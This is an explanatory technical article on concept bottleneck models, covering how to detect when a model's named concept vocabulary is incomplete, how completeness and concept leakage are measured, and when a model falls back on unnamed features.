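# When named concepts are not enough: detecting gaps in a model's concept vocabulary and falling back on unnamed features

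## What is a concept vocabulary, and when is it inadequate?

Concept-based models are machine-learning models that first estimate whether properties with ordinary names are present in the input, such as "bone spur" in a knee x-ray or "black wings" in a photograph of a bird, and then use those estimates to produce an answer. This gives them an intermediate step that a person can read, which most neural networks that classify images lack. Each property is a concept, and the model's fixed list of concepts is its concept vocabulary (many papers write "concept set"). Developers usually choose the list before training, so it may be missing something the task needs. The model may then do worse than a black-box model, meaning a network trained from input to label with no concept layer. It may instead draw on unnamed features, which are pieces of information it computes from the input that have no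 agreed human-readable meaning.

### How a concept bottleneck model works

The standard design is the concept bottleneck model, or CBM. In 2009 researchers were already using named attributes to recognise faces and animals, but networks that skipped the attributes soon overtook those systems. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea. A developer takes an ordinary network, resizes one of its layers to have one unit per concept, and adds a training term that trains each unit to match its concept. The first part of the resulting network, the concept detector g, turns an input x into k concept values. The second part, the label predictor f, turns those values into the answer, so the output is f(g(x)). The layer of concept values is called the bottleneck because the label predictor receives information about the input only through it.

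Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, formally define a concept as any function from inputs to numbers between 0 and 1, and a CBM as a model whose whole intermediate representation is a list of such numbers. Some of the 2020 models fall just outside this definition because they pass on raw unbounded scores.

Koh and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. The first was grading knee osteoarthritis on a four-level scale, using 36,369 x-ray observations and ten concepts that radiologists use, such as joint space narrowing. The second was identifying 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The bird dataset, called CUB, has become a common test for these models.

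Every training example carries an input, its correct label and a correct value for each concept. That allows two losses, that is, two measures of error for training to reduce. The concept loss compares the detector's values with the annotated ones, and the label loss compares the final answer with the right one. Koh and colleagues combined them in three ways:

- Independent training fits the detector to the annotated concepts and, separately, fits the label predictor to the annotated concepts too. The label predictor receives the detector's own, imperfect values only at test time.
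- Sequential training fits the detector first and then fits the label predictor to the detector's outputs, so the predictor can adjust to the detector's habitual mistakes.
- Joint training fits both at once and minimises label loss + λ × concept loss. The weight λ sets how much faithful concepts count against a correct answer. As λ approaches zero the model becomes an ordinary black box, and as λ grows very large the result approaches sequential training.

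On the knee x-rays, the bottleneck did not increase error. The root-mean-square error was 0.435 with independent training and 0.418 with sequential or joint training, compared with 0.441 for a black-box model. On the birds, the independent and sequential models misclassified about 24% of the photographs, the joint model 19.9% and the black box 17.5%. The joint model's lead over the other two calls for some caution, because joint training may shift the concept values away from their meaning wherever that improves label prediction. Researchers use the term "leakage" for the extra information the values then carry.

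A CBM may lose some accuracy, but it lets people correct its predictions. In an intervention, a person replaces a predicted concept value with the right one at test time, and the label predictor recomputes the answer. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of a cat that is classified as a T-Rex because the detector gives "two-legged" a probability of 0.9. When a user sets "two-legged" to zero, the answer changes to cat.

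Koh and colleagues simulated such a user by looking up the recorded concept values. On the x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. When all ten were corrected, the independently trained model did best, which makes sense because its label predictor had learned from correct values. In a joint model with λ as low as 0.01, using correct values made the predicted grades slightly less accurate.

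An intervention changes only a number inside the model. Correcting the "swelling" value can improve the predicted arthritis grade even if swelling merely accompanies arthritis and doesn't cause it. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) points out in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that interventions can also serve as hints. For example, a radiologist may enter "bone spurs present" before the model has processed the image.

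### What it means for a vocabulary to be complete

Users can only correct concepts that are on the list. If the property that decides a case is missing, a user can set every value correctly and still get the wrong answer.

Mutual information gives an exact way to say when this can happen. It measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another, and it is zero when the first tells nothing about the second. The conditional version measures the same reduction for someone who already knows a third quantity. Write X for the input, Y for the label and C for the true concept values. A vocabulary is complete for a task if

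I(Y;X|C) = 0

which means that someone who knows every concept value would learn nothing more about the label by looking at the input itself. Otherwise the vocabulary is incomplete. Havasi and colleagues call this condition the Markovian assumption. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) puts its failure in terms of probabilities, p(y|c) ≠ p(y|c,x): the chance of a label given the concepts changes once one also knows the input. Exact zeros are rare in real data, and Espinosa Zarlenga asks only for a value close to zero.

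Under this definition, whether a vocabulary is complete depends on the concept list and the task, not on the model. A CBM can therefore lose accuracy even with a complete vocabulary, because its detector may mispredict the concepts or its label predictor may be too simple. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, describe a label that is true when exactly one of two concepts holds. The two concepts fully determine the label, but a linear label predictor cannot compute it.

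"Completeness" also has an older sense, based on a trained network's outputs instead of the true label. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, asked whether a set of concepts is enough to reproduce a given network's predictions, and Kůr and colleagues use the same sense. The two senses differ whenever the network makes mistakes, because concepts that reproduce all of its outputs also reproduce those mistakes. The label is the better reference for deciding whether a model needs unnamed features to get the right answer.

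Yeh and colleagues also give an extreme example of how much one missing concept can matter. Each concept is independently present or absent with equal probability, and the output is 1 when an odd number of them are present. Someone who knows the values of all the concepts but one can still only guess the output, so with twenty concepts, knowing nineteen helps no more than knowing none.

### Why real vocabularies fall short

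Espinosa Zarlenga and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* both describe incomplete concept vocabularies as the usual case outside the laboratory. The most obvious reason is that annotation is expensive, and the knee data show the effect. Radiologists in the underlying study recorded most of the clinical features only for participants who had reached grade 2 or higher in at least one knee, and those features were entered as zeros for everyone else. The recorded concepts therefore could not separate most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees, so Koh and colleagues merged the two grades. They also dropped eight of the eighteen recorded features because at least 95% of the x-rays lacked them, which left too few positive examples to learn from. A model using the remaining ten concepts matched a black box on the x-rays, but on a task that had been simplified to fit those concepts.

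The bird data also favor the method, but for a different reason. Crowdworkers with no expertise in birds labeled the photographs for 312 attributes, and they could disagree about, for example, whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species, gave every bird of that species the winning values, and kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species had. This gave each species its own concept profile, so the vocabulary is complete by construction, as Espinosa Zarlenga notes. To study the more realistic case of an incomplete vocabulary, Espinosa Zarlenga trained an independent CBM on a random quarter of the attribute groups, 22 concepts in all. It classified 47.6% of the birds correctly, compared with 76% for the independent model of 2020, which used all 112 concepts and a different image network.

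In industry, determining the value of a single concept can require taking a machine out of service. Forest, Rombach and Fink (2024), in *Interpretable Prognostics with Concept Bottleneck Models*, forecast how long an aircraft engine will keep working, using one concept for each component that may have begun to degrade. Determining a component's true state takes a costly inspection or diagnosis, so labels are scarce, and engineers need another inspection or diagnosis whenever they want to intervene. Forest and colleagues add that concepts must be general enough for people to understand, which limits how many there are and how much they can express.

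A larger budget would not solve the problem. Someone has to think of a concept before anyone can annotate it, and it is hard to foresee which concepts a later task will need. Other useful properties are hard to put into words. Some newer methods get concept labels from a model trained on images and text instead of from human annotators. They still need properties that can be described in words and a model that can recognise them, and these conditions are hard to meet in a specialised field. Espinosa Zarlenga observes that these methods also tend to perform worse than black-box networks in their own published comparisons.

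*AnyBottle* (2026) criticises annotation-free models for vocabularies that are larger than any task or prediction needs and therefore hard to inspect. Together with the accuracy gap, this means that a vocabulary can be too long to read and still lack concepts the task needs.

### An invented example: reptiles, mammals and the missing "scales"

In this invented example, a CBM has to sort 1,000 photographs of animals into reptiles and mammals. Its vocabulary contains "long legs" and "long tail" but lacks "scales", Espinosa Zarlenga's example of a concept that a model needs to recognise reptiles. The detector detects the two concepts in the vocabulary without error and passes each on as yes or no. The animals then fall into three groups, and all animals in a group have the same concept values.

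| Group | Long legs | Long tail | Animals | Mammals | Reptiles | Right from concepts alone, at best | Right with a black-box model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 500 | 490 | 10 | 490 | 490 |
| B | no | yes | 300 | 15 | 285 | 285 | 286 |
| C | no | no | 200 | 90 | 110 | 110 | 184 |
| All | | | 1,000 | 595 | 405 | 885 (88.5%) | 960 (96%) |

The label predictor has to give the same answer for every animal in a group, so it does best by naming each group's majority class. This yields 490 + 285 + 110 = 885 correct answers, an accuracy of 88.5%. A larger label predictor could not exceed this, and neither could interventions, since the concept values are already right. The black-box model reaches 96% on the same animals, which it was not trained on. The photographs must therefore contain information about the class that the two concepts lack, so the vocabulary is incomplete.

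The uncertainty about an animal's class is 0.97 bits before anyone looks at the animal, and knowing the two concepts reduces it to 0.36 bits on average. If the photograph always determines the class, all of the remaining 0.36 bits is I(Y;X|C), the information about the class that is in the photograph but missing from the vocabulary.

The black-box model gets 75 more animals right than the concepts allow, and 74 of them are in group C. Tortoises and hedgehogs in that group share short legs and short tails, so the majority answer is right only slightly more than half the time. In group A, the concepts get ten reptiles wrong, but the black-box model makes just as many mistakes. Switching to the black-box model for all 1,000 animals would mean losing a readable explanation for the 800 in groups A and B and getting only one more of them right.

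So a vocabulary can be inadequate for a task as a whole but adequate or nearly so for many individual inputs, as it is for most of the animals in the example. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports the same pattern in a clothing-image task. The concepts there fully predict classes such as "trouser" and "dress" but do not fully predict "shirt", "T-shirt" and "ankle boot". The model also had unnamed units alongside its concepts, and their outputs were nearly constant for trousers and dresses but varied widely for shirts, T-shirts and ankle boots.

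Units of that kind form a side channel, which is any path by which unnamed features reach the label predictor. Koh and colleagues had already proposed one in 2020 for incomplete vocabularies, in the form of a direct connection from input to label. They warned that this connection may also carry information about bone spurs, so that a radiologist who corrects the "bone spur" value no longer controls everything the model infers from bone spurs. They suggested restricting the connection with a penalty on its use or an adversarial loss that keeps it from using the existing concepts. Debot and Marra describe an extreme case in which the label predictor relies on the side channel alone.

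Conversely, a model can fail to make up for a missing concept even when it has a way to do so. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) sets up a synthetic task about robots in which one known concept, the shape of the feet, is missing from the vocabulary. Three of the models it tests pass image information beyond the listed concepts to the label predictor, so in principle they could recover the foot shape. Even when every listed concept was corrected to its true value, none of the three beat a black-box network. One had encoded the foot shape but made little use of it.

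## How can one test whether the concepts suffice for a whole task?

In the reptile example, every animal belonged to one of three groups, so counting was enough to measure how much information the two concepts missed. A real image has thousands of pixel values and practically never recurs, so nobody can compute I(Y;X|C) by counting. Researchers instead estimate completeness from the performance of trained models. These estimates are easy to misread because a CBM can perform worse than a black box even when its vocabulary is adequate, or match one despite a poor vocabulary.

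### Completeness scores

Yeh and colleagues built their score around a trained network. The network's early layers turn the input into a list of internal numbers, called activations, and its late layers turn the activations into an answer. A concept is a direction in the space of activations, and its score for an input measures how strongly the activations point that way. A small added function, g, has to rebuild the activations from the concept scores alone, after which the late layers answer as usual. The completeness score is

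completeness = (A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_network − A_chance)

where A_concepts is the accuracy with the best possible g, A_network is the accuracy of the original network, and A_chance is the accuracy of guessing. The score is 1 when the concepts preserve all of the network's accuracy and 0 when they do no better than a guess. If the black-box model from the reptile example serves as the network, and the concepts reach their ceiling of 88.5%, the score is (88.5 − 50) / (96 − 50), or 0.84.

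This score is relative to the network's accuracy, so a vocabulary scores 1 against a mediocre network if it supports the same mediocre accuracy. A g that is too small or badly trained makes the concepts look worse than they are. The test also relies on each concept's score carrying information only about that concept, which is often not the case.

Havasi and colleagues start instead from the Markovian assumption, I(Y;X|C) = 0. Written as a score, the mutual-information version of completeness is

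I(Y;C) / I(Y;X)

or the share of the input's information about the label that the concepts also supply. If each input has exactly one correct set of concept values, I(Y;X) is the sum of I(Y;C) and I(Y;X|C), so the score equals 1 exactly when the vocabulary is complete. In the reptile example the two concepts supply just over 0.6 of the 0.97 bits, a score of about 0.64. That is well below 0.84 for the same vocabulary. Accuracy registers only whether the majority answer is right, whereas mutual information also counts how unsure one remains, and the animals with short legs and short tails leave an observer almost completely unsure.

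The denominator is the difficult part, because nobody knows how much an image reveals about its label. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) note in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* that estimates of mutual information have biases that depend on the number of dimensions, and images have many. A common workaround is to train an image classifier and subtract its average log loss, in bits, from the label's entropy. This gives a lower bound on the mutual information, so a weak classifier makes the denominator too small and the vocabulary look more complete than it is.

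### Three reasons why a concept model falls short

A CBM can perform worse than a black-box model because its concepts lack information the task needs, its concept detectors are poor, or its label predictor is too simple. To separate these causes, a developer has to train label predictors on the true, annotated concept values, which rules out detector errors.

| Comparison | Likely cause of a shortfall |
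|---|---|
| A flexible label predictor on true concepts does worse than a good black box | The vocabulary lacks information |
| The CBM's own kind of label predictor on true concepts does worse than a flexible one on true concepts | The label predictor is too simple |
| The CBM on predicted yes-or-no concepts does worse than the same kind of predictor on true concepts | The detectors are poor |

Parisini and colleagues recommend much the same procedure. They advise developers to train several label predictors on the true concepts, starting with a linear one, and to conclude that the vocabulary is probably incomplete if even arbitrarily complex predictors aren't accurate enough. They also advise training a black-box model to find out how well the task can be done from the inputs. When there are only a few yes-or-no concepts, the most flexible predictor is a lookup table that gives the majority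 class for each combination of values, like the table for the reptiles.

The example from Debot and Marra of a label that is true when exactly one of two concepts holds, known as "exclusive or" (XOR), shows why the flexible predictor is necessary. Given the concepts c₁ and c₂, a linear predictor computes w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b and answers "true" when the result is positive. To get all four combinations right, it must satisfy these conditions:

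- With only c₁ present, w₁ + b > 0.
- With only c₂ present, w₂ + b > 0.
- With neither present, b ≤ 0.
- With both present, w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0.

Adding the two conditions for "true" gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and adding the two for "false" gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These inequalities contradict each other, so no choice of weights works. If all four combinations are equally common, a linear predictor can reach at most 75% accuracy, while a lookup table reaches 100%. A developer who tried only the linear predictor would wrongly conclude that a concept was missing and search for it.

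Testing the concepts one at a time would be even more misleading. The label is true half the time whether or not c₁ holds, so c₁ alone gives no information about it, and neither does c₂, although the two together determine it. Debot and Marra point out that a model with a side channel and a linear label predictor must use its unnamed features to solve XOR, even though the concepts suffice. A model that relies on its side channel may therefore be compensating for a weak predictor rather than a missing concept.

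An incomplete vocabulary and an ill-suited predictor are just as hard to tell apart in experiments. Parisini and colleagues trained label predictors on the true concepts of two sets of computer-generated images. In dSprites, which shows a square, an ellipse or a heart, removing the two concepts for the shape's position reduced accuracy from 100% to 74.9%. When they kept all five concepts but made the label a more complicated function of them, a linear predictor reached 80.7%. In 3dshapes, which shows solid objects in a coloured room, the corresponding figures were 65.5% and 85.9%. One cannot tell from a single low accuracy which problem caused it, which is why Parisini and colleagues call the two problems "degenerate issues".

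### The diagnosis on two incomplete datasets

Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, published the numbers needed for most of this diagnosis. They deliberately shortened the complete concept vocabularies of two datasets. CUB-Incomplete keeps seven of the 28 groups of bird attributes, or 22 of the 112 concepts. These groups cover the shape, length and colour of the bill, the patterns of the head and tail, the colour of the breast and the shape of the wings. AwA2 (Animals with Attributes 2) has 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animals and 85 concepts. AwA2-Incomplete keeps nine of these concepts: black, gray, stripes, hairless, flippers, paws, plains, fierce and solitary. The photographs and classes in both datasets stayed the same.

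The table gives label accuracy before anyone corrects a concept, averaged over three training runs for the CBM and the black box. The CBM passes on only yes-or-no values, so its concept scores cannot carry fine-grained extra information.

| Dataset | Concepts | Linear predictor on true concepts | CBM with yes-or-no concepts | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 112 | 100% | 69.6% | 68.6% |
| CUB-Incomplete | 22 | 84.9% | 47.9% | 64.8% |
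| AwA2 | 85 | 100% | 92.3% | 92.9% |
| AwA2-Incomplete | 9 | 76.2% | 68.2% | 92.5% |

On AwA2-Incomplete, the concept bottleneck model (CBM) scores 24.3 points lower than the black box. A linear predictor given the true concept values still scores 16.3 points lower, so the concept detectors' mistakes account for the other 8.0 points.

Marcou and colleagues tried only a linear predictor on the true concepts, but on these datasets a linear predictor can do as well as any other, because each class has a single profile of yes-or-no values, shared by all its images. A linear predictor can score each class by the number of concepts on which the input agrees with the class's profile, since that count is a weighted sum of the concept values plus a constant. The right class always gets the highest possible count. It can tie only with classes that have the same profile, and no predictor could distinguish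 those using the concepts alone. This argument doesn't apply to XOR, because its class "true" has two profiles, one for each concept. Apart from imperfect training, then, 76.2% is the ceiling for any label predictor on these nine concepts. The black box exceeds it easily, so the photographs contain information that the vocabulary lacks.

On CUB-Incomplete, the CBM also trails the black box, by 16.9 points. But with the true values of all 22 concepts, accuracy would reach 84.9%, 20 points above the black box. Most of the CBM's problem must therefore lie in detecting the concepts, where it loses 37 points.

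The vocabulary is still incomplete, since an accuracy of 84.9% means that some species share a profile. Parisini and colleagues got a similar result, 83.6%, when they trained a flexible network on true values for a 22-concept version of the same dataset. The gap between the CBM and the black box is therefore a poor measure of how incomplete the vocabulary is. Judged by that gap, CUB-Incomplete and AwA2-Incomplete would look about equally incomplete, although the nine animal concepts cap accuracy far below the black box's and the 22 bird concepts do not. Comparing the true concepts with the black box is also flawed, because the 22 bird concepts would count as sufficient. With the table's figures, the formula of Yeh and colleagues gives a completeness of 0.82 for AwA2-Incomplete and a meaningless 1.31, or 131%, for CUB-Incomplete.

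One reason for this odd result is that the black box is a poor standard of comparison on the birds. It had only 4,796 training photographs for 200 species, so it probably misses much of what the images show. The concept list also affects its accuracy, even though it uses no concepts, because Marcou and colleagues gave it a hidden layer with 20 more units than the number of concepts. Shortening the vocabulary cut that layer from 132 units to 42, and accuracy on the same photographs fell from 68.6% to 64.8%.

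The shared labels distort the comparison even more. If a branch hides a bird's tail, the photograph is still labelled with the tail pattern, because the label was copied from the species. A predictor given the true concepts therefore receives facts about the species that the image may not contain. The mutual-information score relies on the assumption that each input determines its own concept values. Shared labels break this assumption, so I(Y;C) can exceed I(Y;X). In AwA2, for example, "fierce" and "solitary" describe a species' habits rather than what the animal in a photograph is doing. The detectors still rank images with a concept above those without it almost perfectly, presumably because they recognise the animal and infer its habits.

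The bird concepts predict species much less accurately when each image has its own labels. *Measuring What Matters* reports a CBM trained on the first 25 species of CUB, using the crowdworkers' original annotations of all 312 attributes for each photograph. With every concept set to its recorded value, it classified 70.6% of the birds correctly in a single training run. With the 112 cleaned-up labels, which are shared within each species, accuracy can reach 100% on all 200 species. Some of this difference comes from noise in the original annotations rather than from attributes the photographs fail to show, but a ceiling measured with shared labels is probably still too high. This strengthens the diagnosis for AwA2-Incomplete, because its nine concepts fall short even with shared labels. It also makes the 84.9% for CUB-Incomplete hard to trust as an estimate of what the concepts could achieve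 from the images alone.

Individually, the bird detectors work well, despite the 37 points lost to detection. A common measure is the AUC, the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a random image with the concept than to one without it, where 50% is guessing. On CUB-Incomplete the average AUC is 97.0%, barely lower than the 97.8% with the full vocabulary, yet label accuracy is almost 22 points lower. Even if each of 22 detectors were right 97% of the time, independently of the others, all of them would be right for only about half the birds. With 112 concepts, many of them overlapping, the label predictor can use the belly concepts to make up for a mistake about the breast. A short vocabulary makes such corrections harder. Some of the loss that the table of causes assigns to the detectors therefore comes from removing 90 concepts, so the three causes are not as separate as the subtraction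 suggests.

The robots in *Measuring What Matters* allow a cleaner test, because a program draws each one from known concept values. A CBM whose vocabulary was the seven concepts that determine the label got 84.5% right, compared with 88% for the black box. When the researchers corrected all its concept predictions, its accuracy rose to 92.0%. The shortfall therefore came from the concept detectors, not the vocabulary. The detector for knees did no better than chance.

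The other vocabulary has twelve concepts. It replaces the concept for whether the feet are pointed or flat with six concepts, one for each type of foot in the training images, but 40% of the test robots have feet of some other type. Correcting every concept raised accuracy from 77.6% to only 85.7%, still below the black box. After correction, the CBM classified 77% of the robots with unfamiliar feet correctly and 92% of the rest, compared with 91% and 93% with the seven-concept vocabulary. So the longer vocabulary is the incomplete one, and most of the errors that remain after correction are on robots whose feet it doesn't cover.

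### Why good accuracy proves nothing

A CBM can match a black box even when its concepts don't suffice, because its concept values can carry information beyond the concepts' meaning. Most CBMs pass on a score such as 0.93 rather than a plain yes, and training can make the difference between 0.93 and 0.97 depend on something other than the concept. An incomplete vocabulary encourages this leakage, because the extra information then improves the answers.

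Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread to other parts of the body, which is not among the concepts. If the model detects some sign of spread anyway, it may encode it in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly overwrite that information.

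Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested how well a model performs when a concept is missing. They drew three independent random numbers, x, y and z, and computed seven input features from them. The three concepts are whether x, y and z are each positive, and the label is true when at least two of the numbers are positive. They then trained a CBM jointly, using only the concepts for x and y.

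When x and y have the same sign, the sign of z doesn't affect the label. When they have opposite signs, the sign of z determines the label, so someone who knows only the two concepts has to guess. Each case occurs half the time, so the best possible accuracy from the concepts is 50% + 25% = 75%. (Mahinpei and colleagues put the maximum at about 83%, which appears to be an error.) A network trained on the true values of the two concepts reached 75%. The CBM scored above 90% whenever the weight λ on the concept loss was 0.1 or less.

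It could do so only by getting information about z through scores that were supposed to describe x and y. At λ = 0.1, each of the two scores predicted the sign of z with an AUC of about 75%. Because x, y and z are independent, a score with no information about z would have given 50%. The scores still predicted their own concepts with AUCs of 97% and 98%, so checking the detectors' accuracy would not have revealed the problem. Adding a third, unlabeled unit to the bottleneck did not fix it. The new unit did not consistently learn the sign of z, and the other two still leaked information about it.

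Leakage can occur without joint training. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues trained detectors for "is a four" and "is a five" on images of handwritten digits from which they had removed every four and five. Both concepts are false for every remaining image, so their true values can't help distinguish odd digits from even ones. They then froze the detectors and trained a label predictor on the scores. The predictor distinguished odd from even with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A detector's score depends on how close an image is to the boundary between "four" and "not four", and that distance varies by digit.

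The amount of leakage also depends on technical choices unrelated to the vocabulary. In a small artificial task, the true concept values supported an accuracy of 74.5%. A sequentially trained CBM reached 95.9% when its detector passed on unbounded scores and 89.5% when it squeezed them into the range from 0 to 1. The concepts, data and task were the same, so neither CBM accuracy measures how well the concepts suit the task.

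### Vocabularies of random concepts

A CBM can do well even with meaningless concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues defined each concept by randomly dividing the space of possible images in two, with the concept true on one side and false on the other. The task was to recognise even digits among zeros, ones, sixes and sevens. With 100 such concepts, a CBM that used the detectors' scores reached 92.4% accuracy, compared with 99% for a similar network that used the pixels directly. A predictor that received the concepts as yes-or-no values reached 78.3%, up from 55.8% with a single random concept. Yes-or-no values thus limit the problem but don't remove it, because the answers to enough arbitrary questions describe an image fairly well.

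The same thing can happen with words. In many CBMs without human annotations, the image-text model that supplies the concept labels represents each photograph as a list of numbers and scores each word by a weighted sum of them. If the list has 512 numbers, the scores of 512 words contain the same information, provided that no word's score is a combination of the others. The bottleneck then removes no information, and a linear label predictor can do exactly as well with the word scores as with the original numbers, even if the words were picked at random from a dictionary.

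Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, limit how many concepts each answer can use. They measure this with the "number of effective concepts", the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight for a class. When models are compared at the same small number, a random vocabulary has much less room to reassemble the image model's description. This makes the comparison between vocabularies fairer, but it doesn't test completeness, because a task may need more concepts than the limit allows.

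A simple way to test whether an accurate model of this kind owes its accuracy to the named concepts is to give it the correct concept values. On the 25 bird species mentioned above, *Measuring What Matters* reports 84.8% accuracy for an annotation-free CBM, which gets its concept labels from an image-text model, and only 39.6% for one trained on human annotations. Setting every concept to its recorded value lowered the annotation-free model's accuracy to 44.5% and raised the other's to 70.6%. Accuracy alone would have suggested that the annotation-free model had far better concepts. These figures are again from one training run, but several runs on Derm7pt, a dataset of skin images with seven concepts annotated by clinicians, showed a similar though weaker pattern. Correct values raised accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8% with the clinicians' concepts and slightly lowered the annotation-free model's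 accuracy.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues turned leakage into two scores. Write ĉᵢ for the model's score for concept i, cᵢ for its true value and H for the uncertainty about a quantity in bits. The concepts-task leakage of concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ;Y) − I(cᵢ;Y)] / H(Y))

CTL measures how much more information the predicted concept carries about the label than the true concept does, divided by the total uncertainty about the label. In the example with x, y and z, knowing the true sign of x reduces the uncertainty about the label, which is 1 bit, by 0.19 bits. If the model's score for that concept completely determined the label, its CTL would be 0.81.

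Interconcept leakage is the corresponding measure for pairs of concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ;ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ;cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

ICL is positive when two predicted concepts carry more information about each other than their true values do. Averaging over the concepts gives one CTL score and one ICL score for the whole model.

Parisini and colleagues checked the scores by giving each model's label predictor the true concepts and measuring how much less accurate it was than a predictor trained on true concepts from the start. The correlation between CTL and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 across eight dataset settings. In an extreme case on 3dshapes, two models both predicted the concepts and the labels with an accuracy that rounds to 100%, but when they received the true concepts, one lost nothing and the other lost 67 points. Their training differed only in λ,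 which was 0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second.

The scores detect leakage better than they identify its cause. Leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons when Parisini and colleagues removed concepts, but it also rose in seven of nine when they kept all the concepts and used a linear predictor for a non-linear task. High leakage is therefore a reason to train several predictors on the true concepts and compare them, because only that comparison can show whether the vocabulary is missing something.

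Low leakage doesn't prove that a vocabulary is complete either. A CBM that passes on yes-or-no values from independently trained detectors has almost no leakage, even if its vocabulary is missing concepts. *Measuring What Matters* also computed the scores for four kinds of model on the incomplete robot vocabulary. A model that predicts the label directly from the image until someone corrects a concept had by far the lowest CTL, 0.002 compared with 0.052 for the standard CBM. Until a correction is made, its predictions don't use the concept scores, so those scores don't need to carry extra information.

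The same work contains a test that needs no true concept values, which may be called the self-answer test. The researchers replace each selected concept score with the yes or no it implies, so that 0.7 becomes "yes" and 0.2 becomes "no", and then recompute the label. The answer for each concept stays the same, so if accuracy falls, the model must have been using something in the scores beyond the yes or no.

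The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots whose concepts the researchers replaced. It covers the standard CBM and a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers and so can hold additional information.

| Vocabulary | CBM, own answers | CBM, true values | Embedding model, own answers | Embedding model, true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
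| Complete (7 concepts) | 0.0 | +25.4 | −16.4 | +18.0 |
| Incomplete (12 concepts) | 0.0 | +27.7 | −18.0 | +9.3 |
| Same 12, labeled by an image-text model | −11.3 | −14.7 | −3.6 | −1.0 |
| 12 concepts written by a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 | −5.1 | −3.7 |
| 12 single words chosen by an image-text model | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.3 | −4.1 |

With the three automated vocabularies, the CBM lost about as much accuracy when given its own answers as when given the true ones. The researchers conclude that interventions harm these models because they erase leaked information, not because the new values are wrong. This helps explain where the models' accuracy comes from, but the loss of accuracy does not show whether a vocabulary is complete. The embedding model lost 16.4 points with the complete vocabulary, while the CBM lost nothing with the incomplete one because its label predictor had learned from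 true values and had no extra information to lose.

A fall in accuracy does not necessarily mean that the scores leaked information, because rounding also removes legitimate uncertainty. Scores of 0.55 and 0.99 both become "yes", but the first may reflect real uncertainty, for instance because part of the robot is hard to see. Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that some leakage is harmless. The self-answer test is best used as a quick warning when nobody has the true concept values that the full diagnosis requires.

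### Sufficient compared with what?

Some methods search an existing vocabulary for a sufficient set of concepts. *ReCBM* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to learn which concepts tend to occur together, imply one another or exclude one another, and to use these relations to correct unreliable predictions. The relations also let the model reconstruct some concepts from the rest, so *ReCBM* searches for small subsets from which the model can still reconstruct the other concepts and make its usual predictions.

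The search ranks each concept by the product of two averages over a validation set. The first measures how much the evidence for the correct class changes when the concept's value changes slightly. The second is high when the detector is confident about the concept and related concepts offer little evidence about it. A concept therefore ranks high if the answer depends on it and it is hard to infer from the others. A greedy search then uses this ranking to build the subset step by step. Sui and colleagues report compact subsets with no loss of accuracy.

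They compare against the full model, however, which uses only the concepts in the full vocabulary. A subset can therefore match the full model even when both lack a concept the task needs, such as "scales" in the reptile example. The best label predictor there classifies the animals with long legs as mammals and all the others as reptiles, whatever their tail length. "Long legs" alone reproduces all 1,000 of its predictions, including the 115 wrong ones. Judged only by predictions, this subset would count as sufficient, although it would fail ReCBM's full criterion because leg length does not determine tail length.

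Yeh and colleagues also use a model as the reference, but their model had access to the whole input, so a gap in the vocabulary can still lower the score. In ReCBM, the same gap affects both sides of the comparison and cancels out. A developer can use ReCBM to decide which concepts to drop from a list that is too long to read. To find out whether the original list was long enough, the developer still has to compare predictors trained on the true concepts against both the correct labels and the best available black box.

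## How can one tell that the concepts do not suffice for a single input?

In the reptile example, "scales" is missing from the vocabulary for all 1,000 animals, but its absence matters much more for some of them than for others. If a share p of the animals in a group are reptiles, the uncertainty about the class of any one of them, given its concept values, is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

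Group A, with 2% reptiles, has an uncertainty of 0.14 bits. Group B, with 95%, has 0.29 bits, and group C, with 55%, has 0.99 bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit, so the two concepts leave the class of an animal with short legs and a short tail almost as uncertain as the toss. Group C has a fifth of the animals but accounts for more than half of the uncertainty that the concepts leave across the whole dataset.

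High uncertainty alone doesn't show that a concept is missing. In group C, the black-box model is right about 184 of the 200 animals, or 92%. When there are two classes, a prediction with an error rate of 8% leaves at most 0.40 bits of uncertainty, so the black box supplies at least 0.59 of the 0.99 bits that the concepts leave open. Now suppose that the photographs in group C were silhouettes against a bright sky. The legs and tails would still be visible, so the concept values and the 0.99 bits would stay the same. But the black box might get only 112 animals right, compared with 110 for the concepts, and a fallback would gain two animals. In that case the label is noisy as far as anyone can tell from the image. (A better network might still find something in the silhouettes, so a black box's failure isn't proof.)

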